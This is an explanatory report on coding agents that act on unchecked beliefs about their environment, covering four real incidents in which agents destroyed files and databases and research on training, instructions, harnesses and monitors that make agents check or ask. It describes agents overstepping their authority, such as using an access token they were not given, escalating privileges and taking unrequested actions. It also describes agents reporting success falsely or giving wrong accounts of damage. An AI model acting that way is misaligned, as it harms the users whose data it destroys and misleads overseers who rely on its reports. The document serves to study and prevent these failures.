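Several kinds of evidence can help an agent tell whether a restriction is deliberate or accidental. The clearest is an explanation in the error message, like the one Debian's pip prints when it blocks a change to the system's copy of Python. A comment beside the setting or a line in the project's instructions is nearly as good. If the configuration is under version control, the history shows who added the restriction, when, and often why.

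Without any of these, the agent can consider whether anybody would want the restriction. An invisible character that stops a script from starting serves no purpose, so it is almost certainly an accident. Letting only the administrator read a file has an obvious purpose. The pip setting is harder to judge because it could be left over from an offline installation or be the company's main defence against malicious packages. A deliberate policy would be more likely if the machine had other restrictions, such as limited internet access.

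The lack of a note explaining an access restriction is only weak evidence that the restriction is accidental. As an invented example, suppose that 20 of every 100 such restrictions are deliberate, and that half of the people who add one deliberately leave a note. An agent will find no note in 90 of the 100 cases, 80 accidental and 10 deliberate, so finding none lowers the chance that the restriction is deliberate only from 20% to 11%. If removing a deliberate restriction loses somebody five hours of work, removing one without a note loses more than half an hour on average, while answering a question takes the user a few minutes. People document their settings so unevenly that a search for notes will rarely show whether a restriction is deliberate.

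Knowing why access was refused also does not tell the agent whether it may remove the restriction. A colleague may have locked a shared folder by mistake, but it is still the colleague's folder. Or the user may have set the restriction deliberately and would gladly lift it for this job. The agent needs to know who is entitled to remove the restriction and whether that person agrees. It can sometimes find out who the person is from the machine, but it usually has to ask whether they agree.

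## Real incidents in which an agent acted on an unchecked belief

The agents in these experiments worked in disposable containers, but similar mistakes on people's own machines have destroyed files and databases. In each of four incidents between July 2025 and September 2026, an agent acted on a false assumption about its environment that a harmless check could have exposed. Most of the evidence comes from the people who lost the data.

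### A folder that did not exist

In July 2025, product manager Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal. He asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents into a new one. According to WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), the agent correctly said it could not rename a folder while working inside it, and suggested moving the files to a new one instead. Its command to create the new folder failed, but the agent carried on as if the folder existed.

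The Windows command `move` puts a file into the destination folder if that folder exists. If nothing exists at the destination, it renames the file instead. Suppose an agent moves `a.txt`, `b.txt` and `c.txt` one by one to a missing folder called `project`. The first command renames `a.txt` to `project`. The second gives `b.txt` the same name, overwriting the first file, and the third does the same with `c.txt`. Gupta concluded that he had lost all but the last of his files this way.

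According to *Remediation*, Vanlightly's blog post based on the transcript, the agent afterwards checked its work by listing the original folder, found no files there and declared that stage complete. But the original folder would be empty whether the move had worked or had overwritten nearly all the files. Listing the new folder before moving the first file would have shown that the folder did not exist.

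This is the best documented of the four incidents. *Incident 1178* (2025), in the AI Incident Database's public collection of reports about harm from AI, dates it to 21 July and links to Gupta's bug report and what he presents as the full session record. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* reports that Google did not respond when the news site Mashable asked for comment.

It is less clear why the agent missed the failed command. The command may have failed silently, or the harness may not have passed on the error. Frontpage reproduces a discussion of the case on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, in which one user reported seeing agents that could not tell whether a terminal command had failed.

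### A storage volume shared with production

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. The agent was built into the code editor Cursor and was running Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder described the incident in a post (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

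The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, which summarizes Crane's account, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It used an access token it had found, which the company had not realized allowed such deletions. The volume contained the production data and the recent backups, and a single request deleted all of it in nine seconds.

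The agent acted as if only staging used the volume, but LatestLY reports that staging and production shared it. A read-only lookup of the environments using the volume could have revealed this. The agent's belief is the least certain part of the incident, because the only direct evidence of it is a statement the agent wrote afterwards. It may never have considered what else was on the volume.

The first reports made the loss sound permanent. The Tech Outlook wrote that reservations and new customer sign-ups were gone and that every PocketOS customer was doing emergency work by hand. Railway later helped recover the data and improved its safeguards, according to the AI Incident Database. The length of the disruption is uncertain. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives it as 30 hours, but that summary is machine-generated, and the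 figure may come from Crane's subtitle, which mentions "a 30-hour timeline" of events.

### A live database used as a disposable one

On 28 July 2026, Claude Opus 5 wiped the live database of a developer's personal website. The developer had connected the agent directly to the database and let it run commands and repair the database's structure on its own. *Incident 1676* (AI Incident Database, 2026) and the more detailed *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (roughly, "The database is destroyed. It's my fault"; Antipov, 2026) both rely on the developer's Reddit posts.

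The project used Prisma, a tool that records each change to a database's structure in a file called a migration. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. For this comparison, Prisma can use a shadow database, a disposable one that it empties and rebuilds by replaying the migrations. The agent entered the live database's address as the shadow database's address, so Prisma emptied the live database.

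The reset affected all 22 tables, including those for users and reviews. The migrations folder was also out of date, a case of configuration drift in the strict sense. Prisma rebuilt the structure from these old files, which did not include the tables for blog posts and access keys, so those two tables disappeared completely. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other sources but had to rebuild part of the site.

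Antipov writes that the agent mistook the production database for a temporary one. The agent may instead have known which database it was but not that Prisma empties a shadow database, since the word `diff` suggests a comparison that changes nothing. Comparing the address with the website's settings would have exposed the first mistake, and reading the description of the shadow database option would have exposed the second. Each check would have taken seconds but caught only one of the mistakes.

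### Links that led out of the folder

In September 2026, a developer asked Claude Code to refresh a mirror, a second copy of a project, and it deleted much of the original. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to the agent's handling of junctions, which are links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk.

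Antipov (2026) gives the fullest account in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* ("I broke something"). The existing script could not refresh the mirror copy in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. The old copy contained 614 junctions, which are links to folders elsewhere. The script treated them as ordinary folders inside the copy and deleted the live files they linked to.

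The script logged 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old copy and 48,218 were live. It took 103 seconds, so the developer had little chance to step in. It also damaged the project's local Git history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy in a remote repository.

Before running the script, the agent could have listed the junctions in the old copy and checked where they led. An ordinary preview of the files to delete might not have been enough, because a path through a junction still begins with the old copy's name, so the live files would have looked like part of the old copy.

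The developer's own account is the only source for the scale of this loss. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the developer's Reddit post is no longer online, and Antipov found no independent confirmation of how many files were lost. SC Media UK took its story from TechRadar, so it doesn't corroborate the claim. The mechanism is still credible, because junctions do behave this way and any program that deletes folders has to allow for them.

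### Whether loose permissions were the real cause

Many people who read about these incidents blamed the users. They argued that an agent will sometimes be wrong, just as a person or an ordinary script will, so owners should limit what it can reach and keep backups. One commenter on Slashdot pointed out that shell scripts have long deleted the wrong files because they kept running after a command to change folders failed. The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the PocketOS loss partly to the decision to give an agent access to production. Antipov makes a similar point about the Opus 5 incident, in which the agent could run dangerous commands on the live database without restricted roles or manual approval.

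Some users accept part of the blame. The developer Grigorev told Fortune (2026) that he hoped people would learn from his mistakes and build safeguards into their work. Crane mainly blames the companies, Cursor for its agent and Railway for its interface. Railway accepted the deletion without asking for confirmation, and it stored the backups on the volume they were supposed to protect.

The argument about permissions is strong for some of the incidents and weak for others.

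| Incident | Would a harmless check have helped? | Would narrower access have helped? | Would a separate, current backup have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Yes, listing the new folder | Hardly, because the job was to move these files | Yes |
| PocketOS | Probably, looking up what used the volume | Yes, a token limited to staging could not have deleted it | Yes, recovery would not have depended on Railway |
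| Opus 5 | Yes, but the right check depends on the mistake | Yes, read-only access would have blocked the reset | It did, for most of the data |
| Windows junctions | Yes, listing the links | Only if the limit took account of where the links led | Yes |

Gupta could not have used Gemini CLI for this job without letting it move his files, so his incident is the clearest evidence that a false belief about the environment can do damage even when the agent has no more access than the task needs. The junctions incident also supports this, if the developer's account is accurate. Claude Code had to edit the live project for its other jobs, and a rule that allowed deletions only under the mirror's path could have allowed the script to run.

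There is a much stronger case for blaming the permissions in the Opus 5 incident. The developer gave the agent write access to a live database when the agent could have worked on a copy. With read-only access, the same mistaken command would have produced only an error message.

The PocketOS incident involved failures in both access control and the agent's behavior. The token was too powerful, and better limits at Railway would have prevented the deletion whatever the agent believed. PocketOS can also fairly be criticized for leaving such a token where the agent could reach it. But the company had not given the agent that token for the staging job, so the agent exceeded its authority by using it.

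Asking people to approve each deletion might not have prevented these losses. In *I let Claude delete my local OneDrive*, a user describes approving a deletion after reading a table of Claude's conclusions about which folder was which. The user had not checked the folders, so the approval added no new information. The user later estimated that checking would have taken 30 seconds.

Backups also have to be stored where the agent can't delete them. AI Productivity's *Claude Code Nuked a Developer's Production Database and 2.5 Years of Records* describes another incident, in which the agent deleted a production database along with the snapshots that would normally have allowed the developer to restore it. PocketOS had also lost its backups along with its data.

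Permissions and backups explain why a wrong action did so much damage, but not why the agent chose it. With a good backup, Gupta would have recovered his files, but the agent would still have moved them to a folder that did not exist and reported success.

### What an agent's explanation is worth

The agent's own words made the headlines in all four incidents. After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain itself, and it wrote that it had "guessed instead of verifying" and had not read Railway's documentation. Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'* also quotes it as saying that it should have asked first. The model produced this apparent confession the same way it produces any other text, by continuing the conversation. Because the conversation already included the deletion and Crane's demand for an explanation, an admission of guilt was a likely continuation whether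 or not it described what led to the deletion.

Gemini told Gupta that its commands had sent his files to "an unknown location". If his analysis is right, this was wrong, because the commands had overwritten nearly all of the files and there was no such place to search. A commenter in *Another AI fail*, a forum thread about the case, objected at the time that Gemini's explanation made no sense.

A wrong explanation can also make a loss worse. In July 2025, an agent from the coding service Replit deleted the production database of the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. The agent apologized for a "catastrophic failure on my part" (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*). It also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, according to Vanlightly. He tried anyway and got it back, but he would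 have given it up if he had trusted the agent.

Programmers disagree about whether it is worth asking an agent why it did something. In the front-page Hacker News discussion, one said that a model can only play the part of a person answering the question. Another replied that the model can still read the session record, sometimes including parts the user can't see, much faster than a person can. A third suggested showing the model a made-up record of things it never did and asking it to explain them, and predicted that it would give reasons for those too.

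An agent's explanation can help an investigator decide where to look. For example, anyone with the trajectory can check an agent's claim that it never opened Railway's documentation. But the trajectory can't confirm an agent's claim that it guessed, so that claim adds little to the evidence of its actions. We therefore have to infer what each agent believed in these four incidents from its commands. That inference is fairly safe for Gemini CLI, which moved files to the missing folder one after another, and much less safe in the PocketOS incident.

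An agent's report of damage is more useful than its explanation of its motives. In the Opus 5 and junctions incidents, the agent told the developer that it had destroyed something, and the developer could confirm this by looking. Opus 5 first wrote that it had to stop and check for possible damage, then reported that the database was gone. An early report of damage can stop a user from overwriting deleted files that might still be recoverable.

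### Why these incidents give no rate

We can't calculate how often agents cause such losses, because public reports provide neither the number of losses nor the number of sessions in which one could have happened.

Many losses are never reported. In the frontpage thread, several users mentioned that Claude had deleted a whole file when they had asked it to remove one function or one test. They could restore the file from Git or undo the deletion another way, so they had little reason to file a report. When an unchecked belief happens to be right, there is no incident to report. The reports therefore over-represent large losses and owners without good backups, which makes poor backups look more typical of agent mistakes than they are.

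Other reports blame an agent for something it did not do. In March 2026, a user reported that Claude Code was discarding unsaved changes to a project every ten minutes. In *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent*, Bob (2026) repeated this as fact and called the evidence thorough. The evidence included more than 95 log entries at exact ten-minute intervals and a test that seemed to rule out other programs. The user later found that a tool he had built and left running on the same machine was discarding the changes.

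A count of news articles would include some incidents more than once. The AI Incident Database lists three reports of the Opus 5 incident, and one dates it to early August, although Antipov had already written about it on 30 July. Someone working from the articles could easily record two incidents. Counting database entries would give too low a number, because the database groups similar cases as variants under the first one.

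The number of sessions is even harder to find. On Cursor's forum, a reply in *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows* called the problem "familiar" and explained that a badly quoted path can be cut short to the root of the drive, so the command deletes far more than intended. The reply gives no count of the users affected or of those who had run such commands safely.

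Suppose people publish reports of 100 such losses in a year. If they report one loss in ten, and agents run 10 million sessions, the rate is one loss in 10,000 sessions. If they report every loss, and agents run a billion sessions, the rate is one in 10 million. The same 100 reports are consistent with both rates, though one is a thousand times the other.

For the same reason, the reports cannot show which company's agents are safest. Three of the four incidents involved Claude models, and Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes another, in which the agent mistook a home directory for a temporary backup. But a widely used agent can produce more reports even if it makes fewer mistakes per session. Other companies' agents have had similar accidents. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user who had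 redirected Windows folders such as Downloads to a second drive reported that Codex, running GPT-5.4, wiped about 240 gigabytes from one of those folders.

The experiments do not provide the missing rate either, because nobody knows how often errors like the ones Jha and colleagues planted occur in ordinary sessions. Most of the unsafe behaviour they counted also would not have destroyed anything.

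## What makes agents check, ask or hold back

Researchers can test whether a different model, instruction or harness prevents damage by changing one of these and keeping the rest the same, which public incidents don't allow. Most such experiments use prepared tasks, but *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports one on the everyday work of engineers at Meta, in which half of the agents received automatic corrections. The table gives one result for each kind of change.

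| Change | Measure | Before | After | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on altered environments (Qwen3-8B) | Altered tasks passed | 11.1% | 27.6% | Singh and colleagues |
| High reasoning effort instead of low (GPT-OSS-120B) | Planted solutions used, of those seen | 17.7% | 45.7% | Engländer and colleagues |
| A statement of what the agent may do (GLM-4.6 in Claude Code) | Runs with unrequested actions | 17.1% | 0.0% | Qu and colleagues |
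| OpenHands instead of Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | Runs with unrequested actions | 27.7% | 1.1% | Qu and colleagues |
| Automatic corrections during the run | Tool calls that failed | 5.29% | 5.07% | Nanda and colleagues |

You can't rank the changes by these numbers, because some rows count successes and others count problems. An agent that gets past more obstacles may also get past those put there on purpose.

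### Training on altered environments

Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. They trained some versions only in original environments and gave others half their training in altered copies from AGNI. None of the training tasks appeared in the final test. The table shows the results on Endless Terminals for two training methods, GRPO and ECHO. The last column divides the score in altered environments by the score in original ones.

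| Further training of Qwen3-8B | Original tasks passed | Altered tasks passed | Gap in points | Altered ÷ original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 0.20 |
| GRPO, original environments only | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 0.20 |
| ECHO, original environments only | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 0.38 |
| GRPO, original and altered versions of different tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 0.49 |
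| GRPO, original and altered versions of the same tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 0.49 |
| The same, with a label for each action's purpose | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 | 0.59 |

Ordinary training with GRPO raised the model's scores on both original and altered tasks but widened the gap between them from 29.2 to 45.8 points. The model was still about as fragile as before, since it passed altered tasks about a fifth as often as original ones both before and after training.

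Adding altered environments to training raised the success rate to 27.6% when the environment had changed, and barely lowered it in the original environments. But ECHO reached 26.3% without any altered environments, so changing the training method alone brought nearly as large a gain.

For the last row, the researchers had the model label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Adding this request to the prompt of an already trained model raised its altered score from 29.5% to 32.6%. Training a model with the request from the start raised the score to 37.9%. The researchers also tried extra rewards for certain patterns of labels. Two added less than a point, and the third, for "diagnosed exploration", lowered the score to 25.1%. The rewards changed how often the model used each label, so it may have learned to use the "diagnose" label more readily than it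 learned the behavior.

The best of these scores is still about half of GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5 designed the changes for both the practice tasks and the test, so the trained model may partly have learned what kind of change to expect. On TB-Lite, whose tasks come from another source, the success rate after a change rose from 2.7% to at most 5.0% with training on altered environments.

Engländer and colleagues had less success with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate recorded runs. They tried three recipes to make Cohere's Command A Reasoning use what it came across. One removed files partway through a run and put them back, to imitate a changing environment. None made the model use planted solutions more often.

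The range of training tasks also mattered. A version of the model trained only on AppWorld tasks passed 44.2% of AppWorld test tasks on a single attempt, compared with 34.5% for a version trained on a broader collection of terminal tasks. With ten attempts per task, the broadly trained version solved more tasks at least once (69.0% against 65.8%). It also used the planted solution in more runs (6.3% against 3.7%). Narrow training seems to have taught the model one good approach but made it less likely to try others.

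Engländer and colleagues suspect that imitation is part of the problem. In a recorded expert run, each output tends to fit the expert's plan, so the model practises fetching what it expects and rarely sees a plan fail. Singh and colleagues used reinforcement learning in altered environments, where the model's own plans failed. That may explain why reinforcement learning worked better, but the two studies also measured different things.

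### What a reward for finishing can teach

GRPO compares each attempt with the average of a group of attempts at the same task. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task whose output folder is read-only. In two, it restores write access and finishes, earning 1 point each time. In the other six, it stops and reports the restriction, earning nothing. The average is 0.25, so the two attempts that changed the permissions score 0.75 above it, and the six that stopped score 0.25 below it. Training then makes the model more likely to change permissions and less likely to report, regardless of why the folder was read-only.

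AGNI could strengthen this lesson because it keeps only tasks that GPT-5.5 solved at least once, so stopping is never the best answer in training. The way the training works suggests that trained models would also override deliberate restrictions more often, but Singh and colleagues measured their gains in tasks passed, which doesn't test this prediction.

Jha and colleagues suggest training agents to exit gracefully when an obstacle blocks the task. This would mean including deliberate restrictions among the practice tasks and rewarding the agent for stopping at them. What the agent learns would depend on how many of the obstacles are deliberate. Suppose that 90 of 100 obstacles are accidents and 10 are deliberate, and that the agent earns a point for each correct response. An agent that can't tell them apart earns 90 points by overriding everything and 10 by always stopping. Always stopping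 would score higher only if the agent lost more than 8 points for each deliberate restriction it overrode.

An agent that could tell the two apart would earn all 100 points. But it can learn to do so only if the environments contain the evidence, such as a comment beside the setting or a simulated owner who answers questions. AGNI's rule against mentioning the change in files or comments would remove much of that evidence.

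### More thinking before each action

Reasoning effort is easier to change than training, since users can often set it. Singh and colleagues varied it in three models. When GPT-5.4-mini went from low to high effort, its success in altered environments rose from 41.5% to 61.9%, and its gap shrank from 44.0 to 32.6 points. GPT-OSS-120B also improved, from 22.2% to 35.3%, but its gap shrank by only four points. Kimi K2.6 did best at medium effort, with 74.7%, and fell to 70.8% at high effort.

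Engländer and colleagues found a similar benefit on SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-OSS-120B used the planted solution in 0.8% of runs at low effort and 17.4% at high effort. On AppWorld, the rate stayed near zero at every effort level.

However, when Jha and colleagues ran GPT-5 at four levels of effort, they found unsafe behaviour at every level and no decline as effort increased. Privilege escalation, bypassing limits on remote access and weakening connection security generally became more common. The trend in privilege escalation is rough, because only about 36 runs at each level involved a file that the agent was not allowed to read.

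These findings are compatible because the same improvement in problem-solving can raise both figures. Extra thinking helps an agent work out what an error means and find other ways to reach its goal. In the read-only folder example, an agent that thinks little might repeat the failed command until it runs out of steps, while one that thinks more might work out that the permissions are the cause and change them. Singh and colleagues would count this change as successful adaptation, and Jha and colleagues might count it as an unsafe change to access rules.

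An agent also can't reason its way to a fact it can't observe, such as why somebody locked the folder, but the user can explain it in a sentence.

### What the instructions say

Qu and colleagues tested such sentences by writing two versions of each of 76 requests, identical except that one included a statement of what the agent was allowed to do. In Claude Code, GLM-4.6 took unrequested actions on none of the 76 tasks with the statement and on 13 without it. MiniMax-M2.7 did so on 3 tasks with the statement and 16 without it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 3 with it and 12 without it.

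The direction of the effect is credible because it was the same in all three models, but its size is uncertain. When Qu and colleagues also varied the style of the request, the files and other features across 500 tasks, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 to 2.6 points. In the smaller test, MiniMax-M2.7's rate without the statement was 21.1% in one batch and 6.6% in another.

Qu and colleagues regard a statement of scope as a flaw in a benchmark, because the agent can check its actions against the text instead of working out the limits itself. Such a statement is useful to users for the same reason. But it can rest on a false assumption too. For example, a user who lets an agent clear a staging volume may not know that the volume also holds production data, and the permission does not protect that data.

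Simply rewording a request makes less difference. Jha and colleagues worded each request in two or three ways without adding limits, and the share of unsafe runs for each type of error varied by only 3 to 17 percentage points between wordings.

Users can also tell the agent what to do when it gets stuck. In one set of tests from 2026, an explicit order to stop and report reliably kept agents from bypassing file restrictions, while softer warnings did not. The same kind of order helped in Zhu and colleagues' missing-tool tests. It probably works because it lets the agent complete the request by reporting the problem, whereas a warning alone gives it no approved way to end an unfinished task.

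Instructions can also encourage checking. When Engländer and colleagues told agents to explore their environment before acting, success on the unmodified versions of their three benchmarks rose by an average of 2.6 points. On Terminal-Bench, telling agents that they must investigate every file they discovered before going on led to the most use of planted solutions and the best score on the unmodified tasks.

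A user could combine these findings in two lines of an instruction file: "You may change files under `src` and install packages in the project's virtual environment. If anything else blocks you, stop and tell me what it is." The agent could then install the missing pytest without asking, but it would stop and ask the user about a locked file.

### What the harness allows

An agent's tools affect how closely it looks at its surroundings. Engländer and colleagues compared agents that had only a shell with agents that also had a dedicated file editor. Agents with the editor solved more tasks in every combination of model and harness, but were less likely to use a planted solution they had seen. Removing the editor roughly doubled the use of planted solutions. The researchers suspect that agents with an editor go straight to editing, while those without one have to read more first. The higher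 success rate probably matters more for most jobs, so removing tools seems a poor general remedy.

Differences between whole harnesses can be much larger. Agents in OpenHands, which Qu and colleagues describe as asking before it continues, took unrequested actions in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on which of three models they used. In Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, agents using the same models did so in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs. The caution did not seem to reduce task completion, as agents in OpenHands completed 74.8% of tasks and those in the other harnesses 69.9% to 73.5%.

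This comparison does not isolate the effect of asking, though, because the harnesses differ in many other ways and the OpenHands figures leave out runs that timed out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had a low rate in OpenHands but not in *SNARE*, the later benchmark.

A harness that does well on one kind of behaviour may do badly on another. Jha and colleagues ran GPT-5 in four harnesses. In 36 runs per harness, the machine denied the model access to a file. The model escalated in 30 of these runs in Magentic-One, 17 in Codex, 11 in Claw Code and 8 in HAL. Yet HAL accounted for more than half of the cases in which GPT-5 contacted outsiders or prepared to. In Codex, the agent disclosed 86% of its unsafe behaviours to the user, the highest share, but it also made 94 of the 110 false or unsupported claims.

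A harness can also limit the number of steps. Jha and colleagues compared their five-step limit with three others.

| Steps allowed | Unsafe runs prevented | Successful error-free runs cut short |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69.8% | 49.8% |
| 5 | 50.1% | 35.5% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 10.6% |
| 20 | 5.3% | 4.4% |

No limit in the table prevents most of the unsafe runs without ruining a large share of the good ones. The last column covers only runs without an error, so it leaves out the effect on agents that meet an error and need extra steps to find the cause. A strict limit would cut off careful agents along with reckless ones, and it could leave a job half finished, with only some of the files moved.

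### Correcting an agent while it works

Wink, a system built by Nanda and colleagues, steps in only when something seems to be going wrong. A second model reads the trajectory at regular intervals, without holding up the agent, and looks for loops, repeated tool errors, unrequested changes and departures from the user's instructions. It found at least one of these problems in 29% of a sample of about 43,000 trajectories from Meta. When it detects a problem, Wink adds a reminder, hidden from the engineer, to the agent's conversation. In one case, an agent called the shell incorrectly when it tried to run some tests. The reminder included the missing step, running the script `activate.sh` first, and the command then worked.

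The results vary greatly by measure. According to a model acting as judge, agents recovered in 90.9% of runs with one correction and 79.1% of runs with several. In the 15-day live test, however, the group with corrections had only 4.2% fewer failed tool calls than the group without them. Engineers also had to step in 4.2% less often, and agents used 5.3% fewer tokens.

The recovery rates have no comparison group, so they include agents that would have recovered anyway. Nanda and colleagues mention cases in which the reminder arrived after the agent had already fixed the problem. The live test has a comparison group, but it averages over all sessions, including the majority in which nothing went wrong. In a separate experiment, the second model found a problem in 18.6% of its checks when it only watched, and in 15.1% when Wink also sent corrections. That reduction of about a fifth is probably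 the fairest summary of the reminders' effect on the problems they targeted.

Nanda and colleagues also read a sample of the runs that did not recover. In 37% of these, the agent ignored the reminder, and in 22% it ended the task too early. More advice is unlikely to help an agent that ignores the advice it already has, so a harness that must prevent a particular action should block it.

Sometimes a reminder led the agent to end its turn and ask the engineer a question. Nanda and colleagues call the extra turns "not ideal", although they consider these corrections justified. If the agent was about to go beyond its instructions, a question may have been the best outcome, but a company that measures success by how rarely engineers step in would count it against the agent.

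### One deletion, step by step

Checks matter most before an action that the agent can't undo. Suppose the user asks an agent to free some disk space on her Linux laptop by deleting `/home/ana/shop-old`, an old copy of her project. The agent's plan assumes that the path leads where it seems to, that the folder contains nothing unique, and that nothing still uses it. Engineers limit drift by comparing the record with the real system, previewing changes, and keeping the old version until the new one has proved itself. The agent can apply the same ideas here:

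1. Find out where the path leads. The command `realpath /home/ana/shop-old` prints the folder's true location, even if part of the path is a link. The agent also lists any links inside the folder and any other disks attached there.
2. Compare the folder with the record, which in this case is the user's statement that it is an old copy. The command `diff -rq /home/ana/shop /home/ana/shop-old` lists the files that differ or that exist in only one of the two folders. If it prints `Only in /home/ana/shop-old: invoices`, the agent stops and asks.
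3. Rename the folder to an unused name, such as `shop-old-delete`, then run the project's tests and start the application. If either of them needs the old folder, it will probably fail now, and the agent can restore the old name.
4. Count the files in the live project, repeat the first step under the new name, and delete the folder with `rm -r`.
5. Check that the folder has gone and that the live project still has the same number of files. Then run the tests and start the application once more.

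The agent should leave out the `-f` flag in the fourth step, because it makes `rm` report success even if the folder does not exist. Engineers usually want this so that the command is safe to repeat, but it would also hide a mistake in the path.

The fifth step has to be a check that would fail if something had gone wrong, unlike the agent's look at the original folder in Gupta's case. In *DeployBench*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) show that weak checks are common. They asked five models to get published research software running on a fresh machine, then ran a hidden test based on an experiment from each paper. In 102 of the 181 failed runs, the agent stopped on its own, and in 60 of those 102 it reported success.

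Many of these agents had checked their work. GPT-5.3-Codex ended 12 failed runs this way and had run a meaningful check in all of them, but it tested the wrong thing or too little. In one run, it tested a single library on a toy model and declared the job done, although the paper's experiment needed another package that it had never installed. Similarly, an agent that checks only whether `shop-old` is gone would not learn whether the shop still works.

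Even when the agent follows every step, the routine misses some mismatches.

| False assumption | Does the routine reveal it? |
|---|---|
| The path leads to the old copy | Yes, in step 1 |
| Every file in the folder also exists in the live project | Yes, in step 2 |
| The application does not need the folder | Usually, in step 3, if the tests or the startup use it |
| No other program needs the folder | No, if the program runs only once a month |
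| Nobody will add a file before the deletion | No, if the file arrives after the comparison |
| The user is entitled to delete the folder | No, if it belongs to a colleague and nothing on the machine shows this |
| The agent is on the machine that the user means | No, if the other machine has the same folders |

A monthly job that reads from the old folder is a latent error, like the wrong path in Squid. The agent could search the machine's scheduled tasks for the folder's name, but the search would miss a job that runs on another computer. Keeping the renamed folder for a month would be safer, but it would free no disk space during that month.

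If the agent is on the wrong machine, all of its checks can pass, because their results are correct for that machine. Running `hostname` would give the agent the machine's name to compare with the user's request. But somebody has to realize that the agent is assuming it's on the right machine before they can add this check to the routine.
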